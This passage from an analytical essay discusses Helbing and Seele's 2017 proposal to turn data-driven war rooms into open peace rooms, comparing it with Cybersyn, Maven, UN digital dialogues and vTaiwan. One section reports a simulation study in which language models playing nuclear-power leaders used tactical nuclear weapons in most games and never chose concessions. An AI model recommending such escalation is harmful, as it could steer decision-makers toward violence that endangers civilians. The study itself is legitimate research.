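# Helbing and Seele's proposal to turn war rooms into peace rooms (Nature, 2017)

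## The 2017 letter, its authors and its other versions

On 28 September 2017 the journal Nature published a one-page letter by Dirk Helbing and Peter Seele, two professors working in Switzerland, titled *Sustainable development: Turn war rooms into peace rooms*. They use "war room" to mean a closed room where a small group uses data, simulations and artificial intelligence to plan for conflict, crisis or business competition. Helbing and Seele want the same kind of technology to be used in "peace rooms", where people would work on threats to peace and sustainability. These rooms would have an international mandate and be open to public view and outside participation.

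The letter takes up page 458 of volume 549, in the journal's correspondence section. According to Nature's *Other submitted material*, a guide for contributors that dates from 2009 or earlier, correspondence consists of letters to the editor on topical matters. The editors limit them to 300 to 400 words and do not usually send them out for peer review. The rules may have changed a little by 2017, but the format had not. The letter is a short opinion piece and reports no experiment. According to the guide, the editors also choose the titles of letters, so Helbing and Seele may not have written the words "turn war rooms into peace rooms".

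On 21 September 2017, a week before the letter appeared, Helbing and Seele published a longer essay, *We Need Peace Rooms, Not War Rooms*, in The Globalist, an online magazine on world affairs. The account below draws on that essay and their other writings, and does not quote the letter.

### A physicist of crowds and a business ethicist

Helbing trained as a physicist and became known for his work on pedestrians. The social force model, which he and Péter Molnár published in 1995, treats each walker as a particle. A driving force pulls the walker towards the speed and direction he or she wants, other people and walls push back, and a computer adds up the forces moment by moment. Lanes of people walking the same way form in the simulation even though nobody programs them in. The Leopoldina's *Professor Dr Dirk Helbing*, a profile by Germany's national academy of sciences, also lists the "slower-is-faster"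 effect, in which, for example, a crowd at a narrow exit can clear sooner when people hurry less. Helbing went on to study road traffic as head of a transport institute in Dresden. In 2007 he moved to ETH Zurich, where he is now professor of computational social science, which uses simulations and large data sets to study social behaviour.

In an interview with the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study, Helbing said that he and his colleagues at first replaced people with computer "agents" and watched them interact, because collecting real data was too slow and expensive. Then Google, Facebook and Amazon began to record the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people. He complained that scientists have no access to much of this data, a problem that bears on the peace room.

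In *Saving Human Lives*, Helbing, Chadefaux and colleagues (2014) treat crowd disasters, crime, terrorism, war and the spread of disease as problems for one science of complex systems. They argue that the usual approaches neglect feedback loops and cascades, where one failure sets off the next, and that a well-designed system can stop a harmful cascade. People can die in a crush although nobody in the crowd means any harm, so redesigning the exits helps more than looking for a culprit. Helbing takes much the same approach to politics, though it may not fit a war, which somebody usually does intend.

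Helbing had presented the subject to practitioners a year before the letter. From 9 to 11 September 2016, ETH Zurich hosted the third Build Peace conference, with 200 peacebuilders from 40 countries, and Helbing gave the host address. According to the abstract, he analysed conflicts as cascades, discussed their triggers, and concluded that a new framework for world peace, compatible with pluralism and diversity, was now possible. He expected the same mechanisms to ease resource shortages and climate change. The abstract does not mention peace rooms, but it contains much of the case for them, including the trust in collective intelligence, which is the ability of a diverse group to solve problems better than its members, or a single expert, would alone. Others at the conference also wanted to use data for peace, and differed from Helbing mainly in having more modest aims. Two trainers taught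 a session on big data for peacebuilding, and the organisers of a 36-hour hackathon asked teams for, among other things, an app to track rumours in Myanmar.

Seele has doctorates in economics and philosophy and spent two years as a business consultant in Frankfurt, according to his author page at The Globalist. He holds the chair of corporate social responsibility and business ethics at USI, the Italian-language university in Lugano. Corporate social responsibility is the study of what companies owe society beyond profit.

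In two 2016 papers, Seele had already applied the peace room's basic idea of redirecting a technology of control to a purpose he considered better. In *Predictive Sustainability Control* (2016), he asked whether algorithms similar to those used in predictive policing, which forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them, could have prevented the BP oil spill or the collapse of the Rana Plaza building. He sketched a system that would identify companies likely to do environmental or social damage, so that others could talk to them, supervise them or intervene. In *Envisioning the digital sustainability panopticon* (2016), he based a thought experiment about sustainability and real-time data on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate unseen. He also discussed the idea's totalitarian potential in that paper.

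Helbing and Seele are a slightly odd pair on surveillance. Helbing wrote in a list of proposals on the blog of FuturICT (2019), a research initiative he led, that an AI system which uses predictive policing to punish nonconformity shares elements of fascism. Their positions are compatible, since Seele wanted to watch companies and Helbing objects to watching citizens, but Seele had been more willing than Helbing to consider what surveillance might be good for.

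### War rooms, big data and dual use

War rooms are older than computers. The British government ran much of the Second World War from the Cabinet War Rooms in Whitehall, and American presidents have the Situation Room, a suite with a staff of about 130. Managers use the term more loosely, sometimes for a team that meets for a few days to deal with bad press.

Helbing and Seele have a more recent kind of war room in mind. In the Globalist essay, they describe military experts and secret-service people who speak and gesture to advanced equipment, which helps them work through massive amounts of data and many scenarios. A scenario is a worked-out course that an emergency might take, and a computer can run it many times with different assumptions. They call such surroundings "cognitive environments", meaning rooms with microphones, cameras and other sensors, whose software interprets what the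 occupants say and do.

It is hard to judge from outside how many real war rooms looked like this in 2017. One civilian prototype was public. RPI's *At the Edge of a Cognitive Space* (2016) describes a room that researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, a university in New York State, were building on an architecture from IBM. In December 2016 the room could register speech, the positions and roles of the people in it, and three gestures, which the university itself considered rudimentary compared with human understanding. An army with a large budget may have been well ahead, but Helbing and Seele name no room, agency or program. They argue from likelihood, writing that it would be naïve to assume that intelligence agencies had no drastic emergency scenarios in their folders. It is sensible to infer from this that such planning goes on, but the argument tells us much less about how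 the planners work or how far they rely on the machines.

Helbing and Seele also say, in a single sentence on business, that big companies increasingly use the same sort of technology, and that this makes a new approach all the more important. They give no example here either, but the remark widens their target considerably, because it makes the closed room a problem even where nobody is planning a war. A few strategists inside it can see patterns in other people's behaviour, while those people cannot observe the strategists.

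Those patterns come from big data, meaning very large collections of data, often about people's behaviour, that computers analyse to find patterns and make predictions. Open University Business School's *Big data, CSR and sustainability* distinguishes structured data, such as financial records, from unstructured data, such as emails, tweets and GPS signals. Traditional statistical methods often cannot handle either at this scale. In *Wake up, folks! Remember how powerful we are* (2017), an interview with the Dutch transport network Connekt six months before the letter, Helbing warned that big data does not automatically reveal the truth and that quantity does not turn into quality. This problem would affect peace rooms as much as war rooms.

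The proposal depends on dual use, meaning that the same technology can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Helbing and Seele do not use the term in the essay, but Helbing and his colleague Evangelos Pournaras had described the idea in a 2015 comment for Nature. They wrote that policymakers hoped to use personal data to "nudge" people towards healthier and greener behaviour by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any. They warned that, without scrutiny and democratic control, the same technology could promote nationalism, fuel hatred of minorities or skew elections.

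The proposal depends on dual use, since equipment that was good only for war would be no help in a peace room. But dual use also makes the change reversible. A simulation of how a food shortage spreads could help a relief agency or, equally, a government that wanted to starve a rival. If the equipment cannot keep a peace room peaceful, rules about who takes part and who supervises must do so, and Helbing and Seele mostly specify rules of this kind.

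### Why 2017

Helbing and Seele begin by noting that terms such as "Cold War" and "Clash of Cultures" were resurfacing in the news. They feared a slide into recession, civil war and societal collapse, at least in some countries. They cite no figures and their evidence is thin, though few readers in 2017 would have found the impression strange.

They connect the danger with a "serious lack of sustainability", but the essay barely explains the phrase. Helbing gave the reasoning in his 2019 list for FuturICT, which refers to *The Limits to Growth*, the report from the early 1970s that made economic and societal collapse in the 21st century a serious topic. He writes that business responded with globalisation and free trade, and that these remedies have almost reached their limits, while some countries suffer from obesity and others from hunger.

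By 2017, people had discussed utopian and dystopian digital futures many times, but Helbing and Seele thought that people tended to forget the more disruptive issue of inequality, meaning the political, economic, social and cultural gap between "digital super powers" and the rest of society. They don't define the term, but given the remark about big business, it presumably covers companies as well as states.

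This last worry, that a few people have the means of analysis and everyone else lacks them, best explains why they proposed a room. A shared place to use those means is an obvious response. Fear of war or of an unsustainable economy doesn't lead naturally to screens and simulations. Someone who fears war might ask for diplomacy or disarmament, and someone who fears an unsustainable economy might ask for a carbon tax.

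### From essay to reprint

Helbing's author page at The Globalist lists thirteen articles between August 2017 and April 2018, most of them about democracy, capitalism and digital power. The peace room essay came out nine days after one on whether a call for a global emergency was mere alarmism, and a month before "Digital Fascism Rising?". It is the only article on Seele's page there, but his publication list at USI includes the Nature letter among four "key publications". He and Helbing wrote for Nature again in 2018, on social justice in China's Belt and Road Initiative.

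In 2019 Helbing and Seele's proposal appeared as a chapter, *From War Rooms to Peace Rooms*, on pages 167 to 171 of the Springer volume *Towards Digital Enlightenment*. USI's catalogue entry for the chapter includes the word "reprint". The chapter is almost certainly a reprint of the Globalist essay, because the two share a subtitle and five pages are too many for a 400-word letter.

Helbing's undated slides for the United Nations, *Two Kinds of Agent-Based Approaches*, cite a preprint from 2016, so he made them in that year or later. One slide, "The New Concept of Peace Rooms", has the essay's list of six features almost word for word, but it is impossible to tell which text came first. Before this slide, Helbing criticises a world simulation that runs on machine learning and "digital doubles" (data models of individual people) and leads to the manipulation of people's choices. After it,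 he turns to a second, participatory type.

The 2019 list on the FuturICT blog is the latest version. It appears under April on the blog, but Helbing mentions a workshop of 11 October 2019, so he must have finished or revised the list after that. Peace rooms are the fourth of its eight proposals, which also include a European "Digital Lab" and a new financial system.

The request also differs between the versions. In the essay, Helbing and Seele propose "an internationally mandated, participatory 'peace room'". They close with a call to move from war rooms to peace rooms, but otherwise leave open what should happen to the existing war rooms. In the 2019 list, Helbing speaks of recasting today's war rooms and says international teams of scientists could run them, but no longer mentions an international mandate. Founding a new institution takes money and a sponsor, perhaps the United Nations,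 while recasting a war room takes the consent of the army, intelligence service or company that owns it, and it is hard to see why the owner would agree.

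## What a peace room is and how existing systems compare

Helbing and Seele define the peace room by comparing it with a war room. In The Globalist they list six additional features that it should have, and give a reason for each:

- more transparency, to reduce possible flaws and increase trust
- a democratic framework of operation, for legitimacy
- interdisciplinary teams that meet international scientific standards, to bring together the best available knowledge
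- supervision by experts in ethics, to ensure responsible use and innovation
- an approach that includes many stakeholders and perspectives, to find solutions that work for everyone as far as possible
- opportunities for civil society to take part, through NGOs, volunteers who help with research, or open calls for ideas, to increase the room's capacity to solve problems

Some of these features are vague. A room that published only one page a year would still be more transparent than a war room that published nothing. A "democratic framework" could mean that the participants vote, that elected governments appoint them, or that a parliament oversees them.

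The six features also don't rule out planning a war. A country could hold an open, expert and well-supervised debate and then decide to invade its neighbour. The peaceful purpose has to come from the room's international mandate, which Helbing and Seele describe as addressing global public issues that threaten peace and prosperity. They say the room serves reconciliation and is not about developing armed peace missions. This excludes sending troops, but it leaves open whether UN peacekeepers could use the room's forecasts. Helbing and Seele also extend the scope to transport, logistics, smart cities, ports, health, education and security. Security work would bring a peace room closest to a war room, and they don't say how the two would differ there.

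The phrase "peace room" was in use by 1984, when Barbara Marx Hubbard, an American futurist, sought the Democratic nomination for vice president and called for a Peace Room in the White House instead of a War Room. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Spreads Her Message of Unlimited Human Potential*, 202 delegates signed the petition that let her address the party convention. She also wanted an Office of the Future to look for breakthroughs and bring innovators together. Leonhard (2021), in *The peace room and Barbara Marx Hubbard*, explains that intelligence services would have catalogued promising ideas as well as threats, and that the vice president would have chaired the room. Helbing and Seele don't mention Hubbard in their essay and may not have known of her. Like theirs, her room would have looked for solutions around the world, but it would have belonged to a single government.

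### City Olympics and earthquake apps

Helbing and Seele's most detailed example is a "City Olympics", in which cities around the world would regularly compete to find the best ways to protect the environment, save energy and resources, and withstand crises. The cities would compete in several fields and in "weight classes", so that a small town would not have to compete with Tokyo. Scientists and engineers would contribute inventions, businesses would contribute products, politicians would mobilise the public, and the media would report on the competition. Every second year, the cities would share what they had learned about technology, organisation and mobilising people, and adopt whatever suited them best. Helbing and Seele would like the results to be open source and carry a Creative Commons licence, so that anyone could reuse and develop them.

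Helbing and Seele don't say who would judge the competition or pay for it. The open licences could also put off some businesses, because a company that has to share a design with its competitors has less reason to spend money on it. The idea is still workable, but the competition needs an organiser, a jury and a shared database, and hardly needs a peace room. They say only that peace rooms "could support" it with data and AI tools. A city that wanted to copy another city's flood defences might simulate whether they would work on its own coast, but its engineers could do that in their own offices.

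The other examples come from a hackathon on earthquake resilience in San Francisco. Participants proposed an app called Amigocloud that would let people report damaged infrastructure by marking it on a map on their phones. Another app, Helping Hands, would let neighbours ask for help and offer supplies, and would match requests with offers locally. Solar-powered "Charge Beacons" would recharge the phones. Helbing and Seele suggest adding workshops with their own power supply, where people could make tools and other objects.

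These proposals need a peace room even less than the City Olympics do. Helping Hands is useful because neighbours can act without waiting for a headquarters, and a Charge Beacon works by itself. Only the damage map needs someone with an overview, who can send a crew to a broken water main before a broken street lamp, and many large cities already have an emergency centre for this. An earthquake may also knock out the phone network, making a charged phone much less useful.

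The essay is about war and reconciliation, but oddly it has no worked example of a conflict. A peace room makes most sense where people who distrust each other have to look at the same evidence, such as when two countries share a river and disagree about how much water a dam would hold back. Existing systems are a better guide than the essay to what this might involve.

### Four existing systems

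In Chile, the government of Salvador Allende tried to use a kind of war room for economic planning. It had nationalised more than 150 enterprises by the end of 1971 and had no experience of running most of them. It brought in Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, to management. The historian Eden Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, describes the project's operations room as a built version of the "war room" Beer had proposed in an earlier essay. Factories sent production figures by telex to a mainframe computer, whose software flagged unusual changes. The room displayed these warnings along with charts of the economy, and a simulator was meant to let policymakers test ideas in advance.

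In a 2024 book extract, Medina describes the room as a hexagon with seven fibreglass chairs, an odd number that prevented tied votes. The chairs had large buttons instead of keyboards, for workers who couldn't type and senior officials who had secretaries to type for them. In *Operative communication* (2022), Vehlken traces the design to cybernetics, graphic design and the teaching of a design school in Ulm, Germany.

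Beer wanted workers to control the system and design the models of their own factories, but this mostly didn't happen. *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of online notes on Medina's book, reports that ordinary workers took no part, trained engineers worked out what to measure, and the screens showed slides that designers had drawn by hand. The staff were supposed to warn a factory first and give it time to solve the problem before telling anyone higher up. In practice, they told the factory, the central telex room and the project's director at the same time.

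The telex network was the most useful part. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972 to bring the economy to a halt, the government used the network to direct fuel, raw materials and vehicles, and Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. The government was soon using a system built to manage factories to outlast its political opponents, who called the system a form of surveillance. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before Allende could move the room to the presidential palace.

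The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is software that serves as a war room for intelligence and targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, the year of Helbing and Seele's letter. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. The system combines data from drones, satellites, radar and documents on a single map. One regional command drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target. A user selects one, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Language models, which Anthropic has supplied, help analysts find patterns and develop possible courses of action.

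In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had more than 2,000. The United States later used it to help strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. These figures measure speed and don't show how many of the targets were the right ones. By March 2026 every American combatant command used the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS's figures imply about 80,000 users, but this estimate extrapolates from 20,000 in May 2025 and relies on a claim by Palantir, the main contractor, that the number doubles every six months.

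Some of the clearest ethical limits on Maven came from a supplier, Anthropic, whose terms restricted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop these restrictions and allow "any lawful use". When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The ethics experts in a peace room would need a more secure position than a contractor has.

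The UN's political department has used AI for almost the opposite purpose, to find out what people in a conflict want. On 8 and 9 June 2020, the UN envoy for Yemen held an online discussion with more than 500 Yemenis about a ceasefire, the peace process and humanitarian aid. *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, an account by the envoy's own office (OSESGY), describes the method. The UN asked a question, and participants answered it and could then read each other's answers without names, while software analysed the views in real time.

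Both participants the office interviewed liked it, as one might expect in an official account, but they also had complaints. The journalist Ahmed Baider had to keep refreshing the page because Yemen's internet was slow. Muna Luqman, co-founder of a women's network, left most of the open-ended questions unanswered because the next one came too soon. She also objected that the peace process as a whole had room for only two parties. The consultation could inform the envoy's approach, but it didn't give participants a seat in the negotiations. *Practical Guidance for Digital Inclusion* (2026), by the Finnish mediation organisation CMI, reports that the UN has since used the platform, made by Remesh, in more than 20 contexts, including Afghanistan, Guatemala and Libya.

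A similar kind of consultation has influenced laws in Taiwan. After protesters occupied government buildings in 2014 over a trade deal with China, the government invited activists to create a better way to communicate with young people. A community of civic programmers called g0v built vTaiwan, a process for discussing proposed laws online and in person. One of its tools is Polis, where people post comments and vote on other people's comments but cannot reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike and maps the groups, which makes it easy to see which comments have support in every group.

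MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes how vTaiwan dealt with Uber. Participants split into two groups, and the group against Uber was about twice as large as the other. Members of both groups then wrote comments that might win over the other side, on topics such as passenger safety and insurance. They ended up with seven that almost everyone approved. Audrey Tang, later Taiwan's digital minister, took these comments into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted similar rules. A transcript of a meeting about Uber on archive.tw (2015) includes the speakers' names. One speaker, a transport official, said he had come to listen as well as to give the government's view.

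But the government doesn't have to act on vTaiwan's results. In 2016 about 450 people resolved a long dispute over online alcohol sales within weeks, and a draft bill went to parliament. Then a new administration took office and withdrew it along with all other pending bills. vTaiwan had handled 26 cases by August 2018, and its *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) gives the total as "more than 28", so it had evidently slowed down a great deal. The organisers say that 80 per cent of cases led to "decisive government action", but they don't define the phrase. Jason Hsu, a co-creator of vTaiwan whom Noveck quotes in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, said that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018.

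Sources disagree about who runs vTaiwan. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* names a government unit as the operator and says officials from the relevant agencies must take part. MIT Technology Review and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung say g0v runs it, which fits vTaiwan's description of itself as decentralised. The Project may have confused vTaiwan with Join, a government petition platform. Tang says that Join incorporates parts of vTaiwan and that participation officers in each ministry help maintain it.

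The following table compares the four systems with Helbing and Seele's requirements.

| Requirement | Cybersyn | Maven | UN dialogues | vTaiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Low: data for managers and officials | Low: classified networks | Partial: shared answers, hidden names | High: public transcript, open-source tools |
| Democratic framework | Indirect: elected government | Indirect: elected government | Weak: UN sets the questions | Partial: open to citizens, not binding |
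| Interdisciplinary science | Yes | Partial: technical and military | Partial: interdisciplinary UN team | Partial: experts take part |
| Ethics supervision | None mentioned | Supplier's terms, which the Pentagon rejected | AI guidance, no panel mentioned | None mentioned |
| Many stakeholders | Mostly managers and officials | Military, intelligence, allies | Yes, with limited reach | Yes |
| Civil society | Planned for workers | No | Yes | Yes |
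| International mandate | No | No | Yes | No |

The list of features only partly separates a peace room from a war room. Maven belongs to a department under an elected president, so it has a democratic framework in a loose sense, and specialists from several fields build and use it. The only features it clearly lacks are openness, independent supervision and public participation.

In these cases, the more open systems also have less influence on decisions. A Maven user can order an airstrike, while 500 Yemenis can inform an envoy, and citizens in Taiwan can shape a bill that the next government discards. Four cases can't establish a rule, but governments may tolerate open consultation partly because they are free to ignore it. Helbing and Seele want a room that is open and changes how leaders make strategic decisions, and none of these systems has done both on questions of war and peace.

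### What the specification leaves out

A web search found no peace room built on Helbing and Seele's model, but some newer projects share part of its purpose. PeaceTech Lab created the Open Situation Room Exchange, a hub for data on conflict zones, for researchers, peacebuilders and policymakers. In December 2025, Principles for Peace (2025) launched the Peace Navigator, an AI platform with 21 years of data on 56 fragile or conflict-affected countries, and opened a trial version to the public. Both projects supply information to people who make decisions elsewhere.

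Helbing and Seele don't name a host for a peace room, so anyone who wanted to build one would first have to find a host. Cybersyn depended on a single government and ended when that government did. A room at the UN could survive a change of government in any one country, but it would depend on the cooperation of member states, including those with the most advanced war rooms.

Helbing and Seele don't give a budget either. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the 2027 fiscal year for Maven and a related battle management platform, while vTaiwan relies heavily on volunteers. A room that dealt with everything from ports to public health would need far more than volunteers could provide, though it might do useful work with a small fraction of what the Pentagon requested.

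Access to data may be harder to arrange than money. The tools that the UN's political department (DPPA) offers to outside users give some idea of what a peaceful institution can obtain without special powers. One uses open satellite data to follow rainfall, temperature and soil moisture, and another searches the official press releases of member states. These could help a peace room notice a drought or a change in a government's position. They wouldn't give it military intelligence or the behavioural data that large companies hold, and Helbing has complained that scientists can't get much of that company data. Helbing and Seele say that peace rooms would provide data to cities, but they don't say how the rooms would obtain it.

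Helbing and Seele also give no rule for making decisions. They want solutions that work for everyone "as much as this is possible", but don't say who decides when it isn't possible. Cybersyn's designers had at least thought about tied votes. A peace room could borrow a rule from Join, where an agency that has agreed to take part must reply point by point to any petition with more than 5,000 signatures and explain what it accepts or rejects. Governments might accept a similar duty towards a peace room because they could still say no, as long as they gave reasons.

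### When openness puts people at risk

Helbing and Seele list transparency first, but people who work for peace often need secrecy. CMI warns that parties to a conflict monitor online discussions and retaliate against activists, and that women and minorities face higher risks. It recommends encrypted workspaces, anonymous platforms that don't track internet addresses, and a ban on storing nonessential participant data. It puts participants' safety ahead of their number, even if this means going back to traditional methods. The danger can continue after the discussion ends. Tim Epple of the research initiative PeaceRep told Monocle's *The Agenda* that data on respondents' ethnicity could fall into the wrong hands.

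Secrecy also has drawbacks. CMI notes that anonymity can let in "spoilers", people who want to wreck a peace process, and that people who never saw the bargaining may reject its outcome. But negotiators may need to suggest a concession without their own supporters hearing of it right away. If a peace room published everything, outsiders could judge whether a deal was fair, but negotiators might not reach one.

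Helbing and Seele ask only for "a higher degree" of transparency, so a peace room could publish its rules, its members' affiliations, its software and its general methods while keeping negotiating positions and the names of sources secret. But they want transparency partly to reduce flaws, and outsiders can't properly check a forecast without the data behind it. Independent auditors could examine the data in confidence, though the public would then have to trust the auditors.

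The right balance also depends on the country. A Taiwanese official can discuss taxi rules in a public transcript at little personal risk, but a Yemeni who criticises an armed group may be in danger if identified. Peace rooms would be most needed in countries like Yemen.

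## The argument for peace rooms, premise by premise

Helbing and Seele never set out their argument step by step. In The Globalist they move from the danger to the remedy in a few paragraphs, and the reader has to supply some of the steps. A fair reconstruction has five premises:

1. If leaders mishandle global crises, the result could be war or the collapse of societies.
2. Governments and companies increasingly plan their responses in closed rooms that run on data.
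3. Systems built on past data recommend past remedies, including war.
4. Broad deliberation among people with different values finds better and more legitimate solutions.
5. The tools of the war room can serve that deliberation.

Helbing and Seele conclude that strategic decisions should move from war rooms to peace rooms. This conclusion depends on some of the five premises more than others. It could hold without premise 3, because even if a closed room gave excellent advice, people could object that nobody had asked them. But if deliberation improved nothing, or the tools were useless for it, there would be no reason to build a peace room.

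Premise 1 is hard to deny because it concerns only what could happen. It includes no probability, so we can't use it to judge how much effort a peace room deserves. Premise 2 looks stronger now than in 2017, given the spread of the Maven Smart System, but it is still weaker for companies than for armies.

### Past data and past remedies

Helbing and Seele's third premise is that if war solved certain problems in the past, a data-driven system will suggest war again, even though an innovation might have brought peace. Whether this is true depends on how the system uses its data.

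In an invented database of 100 past crises, leaders used force in 70, and 28 of those ended well. They negotiated in the other 30, and 20 of those ended well. A system that imitates past choices will recommend force, because leaders usually chose it. A system that compares success rates will recommend negotiation, which worked 67 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for force. So premise 3 holds for the imitating system but fails, in this example, for the comparing one.

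The comparing system can still mislead if leaders mostly negotiated when a crisis was easy to solve. Here are the same 100 crises, divided by difficulty:

| Crises | Force: ended well | Negotiation: ended well |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 of 10 (80%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Hard | 20 of 60 (33%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| All | 28 of 70 (40%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

Force now does slightly better in both easy and hard crises. Negotiation has the better overall record only because 25 of its 30 cases were easy, an effect called Simpson's paradox. An analyst could correct for this, but would first have to judge how hard each crisis was, and five hard negotiations are very few to learn from. Someone also has to decide what "ended well" means and for whom.

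Neither system can recommend an option that nobody has tried. If no two countries in the database ever ran a dam together, there is no success rate for doing so. This is the most convincing part of premise 3, and it holds however good the statistics are.

Language models learn by predicting text that people have written, which resembles imitation. But later training changes their behaviour, and they can draft a proposal that appears in no database. Even so, they may not make peaceful proposals when a crisis calls for them.

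### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

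Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of these cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, but a random accident that Payne had built into the game raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 per cent of all actions.

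These results fit premise 3 rather badly, although they look like an example of it. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a system that copied what leaders did in later crises would have avoided using one. Payne suggests that the models may have absorbed Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, in which case they were imitating strategists rather than copying leaders' decisions. Payne also considers whether the models lack the fear that restrains people. The games provide no way to distinguish between these explanations.

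The game's rules could also explain the escalation. In each turn, territory went to the side that had escalated further, roughly in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no settlement could benefit both. Even a player who knew no history might have learned to escalate under these rules. Payne did not have people play the same game for comparison, but does cite an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

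The effect of deadlines is more useful for Helbing and Seele's case. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games. When the scenario had a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight games. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few games and the scenarios also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that whoever writes the scenario has a great deal of influence over the advice. Outsiders in the room could ask why there is a deadline, or why the scenario has no outcome that both sides would accept. This is a better reason for opening the room than the claim that old data lead to old remedies.

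### Models for reducing conflict

Helbing's research gives some idea of what analysts in a peace room might do. In *Saving Human Lives*, Helbing and colleagues examine the limits of deterrence, starting with crime. In the standard economic account, crime becomes unprofitable once the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the gain. They simulated a grid on which criminals, inspectors and ordinary people interact with their four nearest neighbours and tend to copy whoever does best. When the cost of inspection and the temptation to commit crime are both low, crime comes in cycles. Criminals exploit ordinary people until inspectors catch them and inspectors become more common. Once there is little crime, ordinary people do better than inspectors, who still bear the cost of inspecting, and then crime becomes profitable again. A higher fine doesn't necessarily break the cycle.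 However, the model leaves out nearly everything else about crime, and its players are very different from governments with armies.

Their evidence from Baghdad is closer to war. Using military incident records from 2004 to early 2006, they compared raids on homes with more selective detentions in places where earlier violence had been similar. Within 10 to 12 days, every two or three raids were followed by about one more nearby attack with an improvised bomb than the same number of detentions. This supports the view that heavy-handed operations push civilians towards the insurgents. But soldiers may have raided the places they expected to get worse, the same selection problem as in the invented database.

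Bhavnani, Donnay and colleagues (2013), in *Group Segregation and Urban Violence*, used a simulation to compare proposed futures for Jerusalem. Helbing was one of the five authors. Their computer "agents" belonged to three groups (secular and moderately Orthodox Jews, ultra-Orthodox Jews, and Palestinians), lived in the city's 77 real neighbourhoods and met people nearby, as well as security forces. When members of different groups met, the probability of violence was

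p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(τ − Γ)/λ)).

Here τ is the "social distance", or tension, between the two groups, Γ is the person's threshold for violence, and λ sets how sharply the probability rises as tension passes the threshold. Recent violence nearby and a sense of discrimination lower the threshold, while policing raises it. Agents can also move away from violent areas.

The researchers adjusted social distance, discrimination and a few other settings until the simulated violence resembled the real violence. For 64 of the 77 neighbourhoods, the model correctly showed whether violence occurred between 2005 and 2009, and its incident counts for that period had a correlation of 0.65 with the real ones. For 2001 to 2004, which covers much of the second intifada, the correlation was only 0.33. Many attackers in those years travelled far from home, which the model could not represent.

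They then simulated four futures. Continuing Israeli policy raised violent incidents by 6 per cent, which is within the normal variation between runs. President Clinton's proposed division of the city reduced incidents by 33 per cent, an unofficial Palestinian plan by 42 per cent, and a return to the 1967 border by 52 per cent. But small changes in relations between the groups could outweigh the choice of border. Continuing current policy did about as well as the 1967 border had if relations improved, and the benefit of the Clinton plan disappeared if they deteriorated.

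Bhavnani and colleagues warn against taking the exact percentages seriously, and they left out income and high politics. Even so, the study partly addresses the worry behind premise 3. Past data can help assess an arrangement that doesn't yet exist, provided someone thinks of it and supplies a plausible account of what causes violence.

The study's 1967 scenario had the fewest incidents, but it required Jewish residents of East Jerusalem to leave their homes. A simulation can't settle whether that would be worth it, and the authors don't say. A better model might not have helped much. In *Group Segregation and Urban Violence* (2015), an interview on the website of his university, the Graduate Institute, Bhavnani said that Haaretz had published a scathing critique and that he thought it implausible that politicians would consider the findings.

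### Better decisions and more legitimate ones

Helbing and Seele expect broader deliberation and value pluralism to lead to better solutions in general. Value pluralism is the view that people can reasonably hold different basic values, with no common scale for ranking them. One resident of Jerusalem may care most about reducing attacks and another about being free to live anywhere in the city, even if they agree on every fact in the simulation. Helbing and Seele also appeal to Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher closely associated with deliberative democracy, the view that decisions gain legitimacy from open, reasoned discussion among those affected. They write that the technology for such discussion now exists.

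Premise 4 combines a claim about better decisions with a claim about more legitimate ones, and the two need different evidence. A decision is better if it is based on correct facts and achieves its aim. It is more legitimate if the people affected had a fair say, which gives them some reason to accept it even when they lose. A decision can have either quality without the other. For example, an expert working in secret could make an excellent decision without giving the people affected any say.

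In *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, Mann and Helbing (2016) deal only with getting the facts right. They simulated a crowd that uses many independent factors to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a country's economy will grow faster than usual. Each member watches one factor and votes accordingly, and the majority vote is the crowd's prediction. Members copy those who earn more, so the rewards determine which factors the crowd watches.

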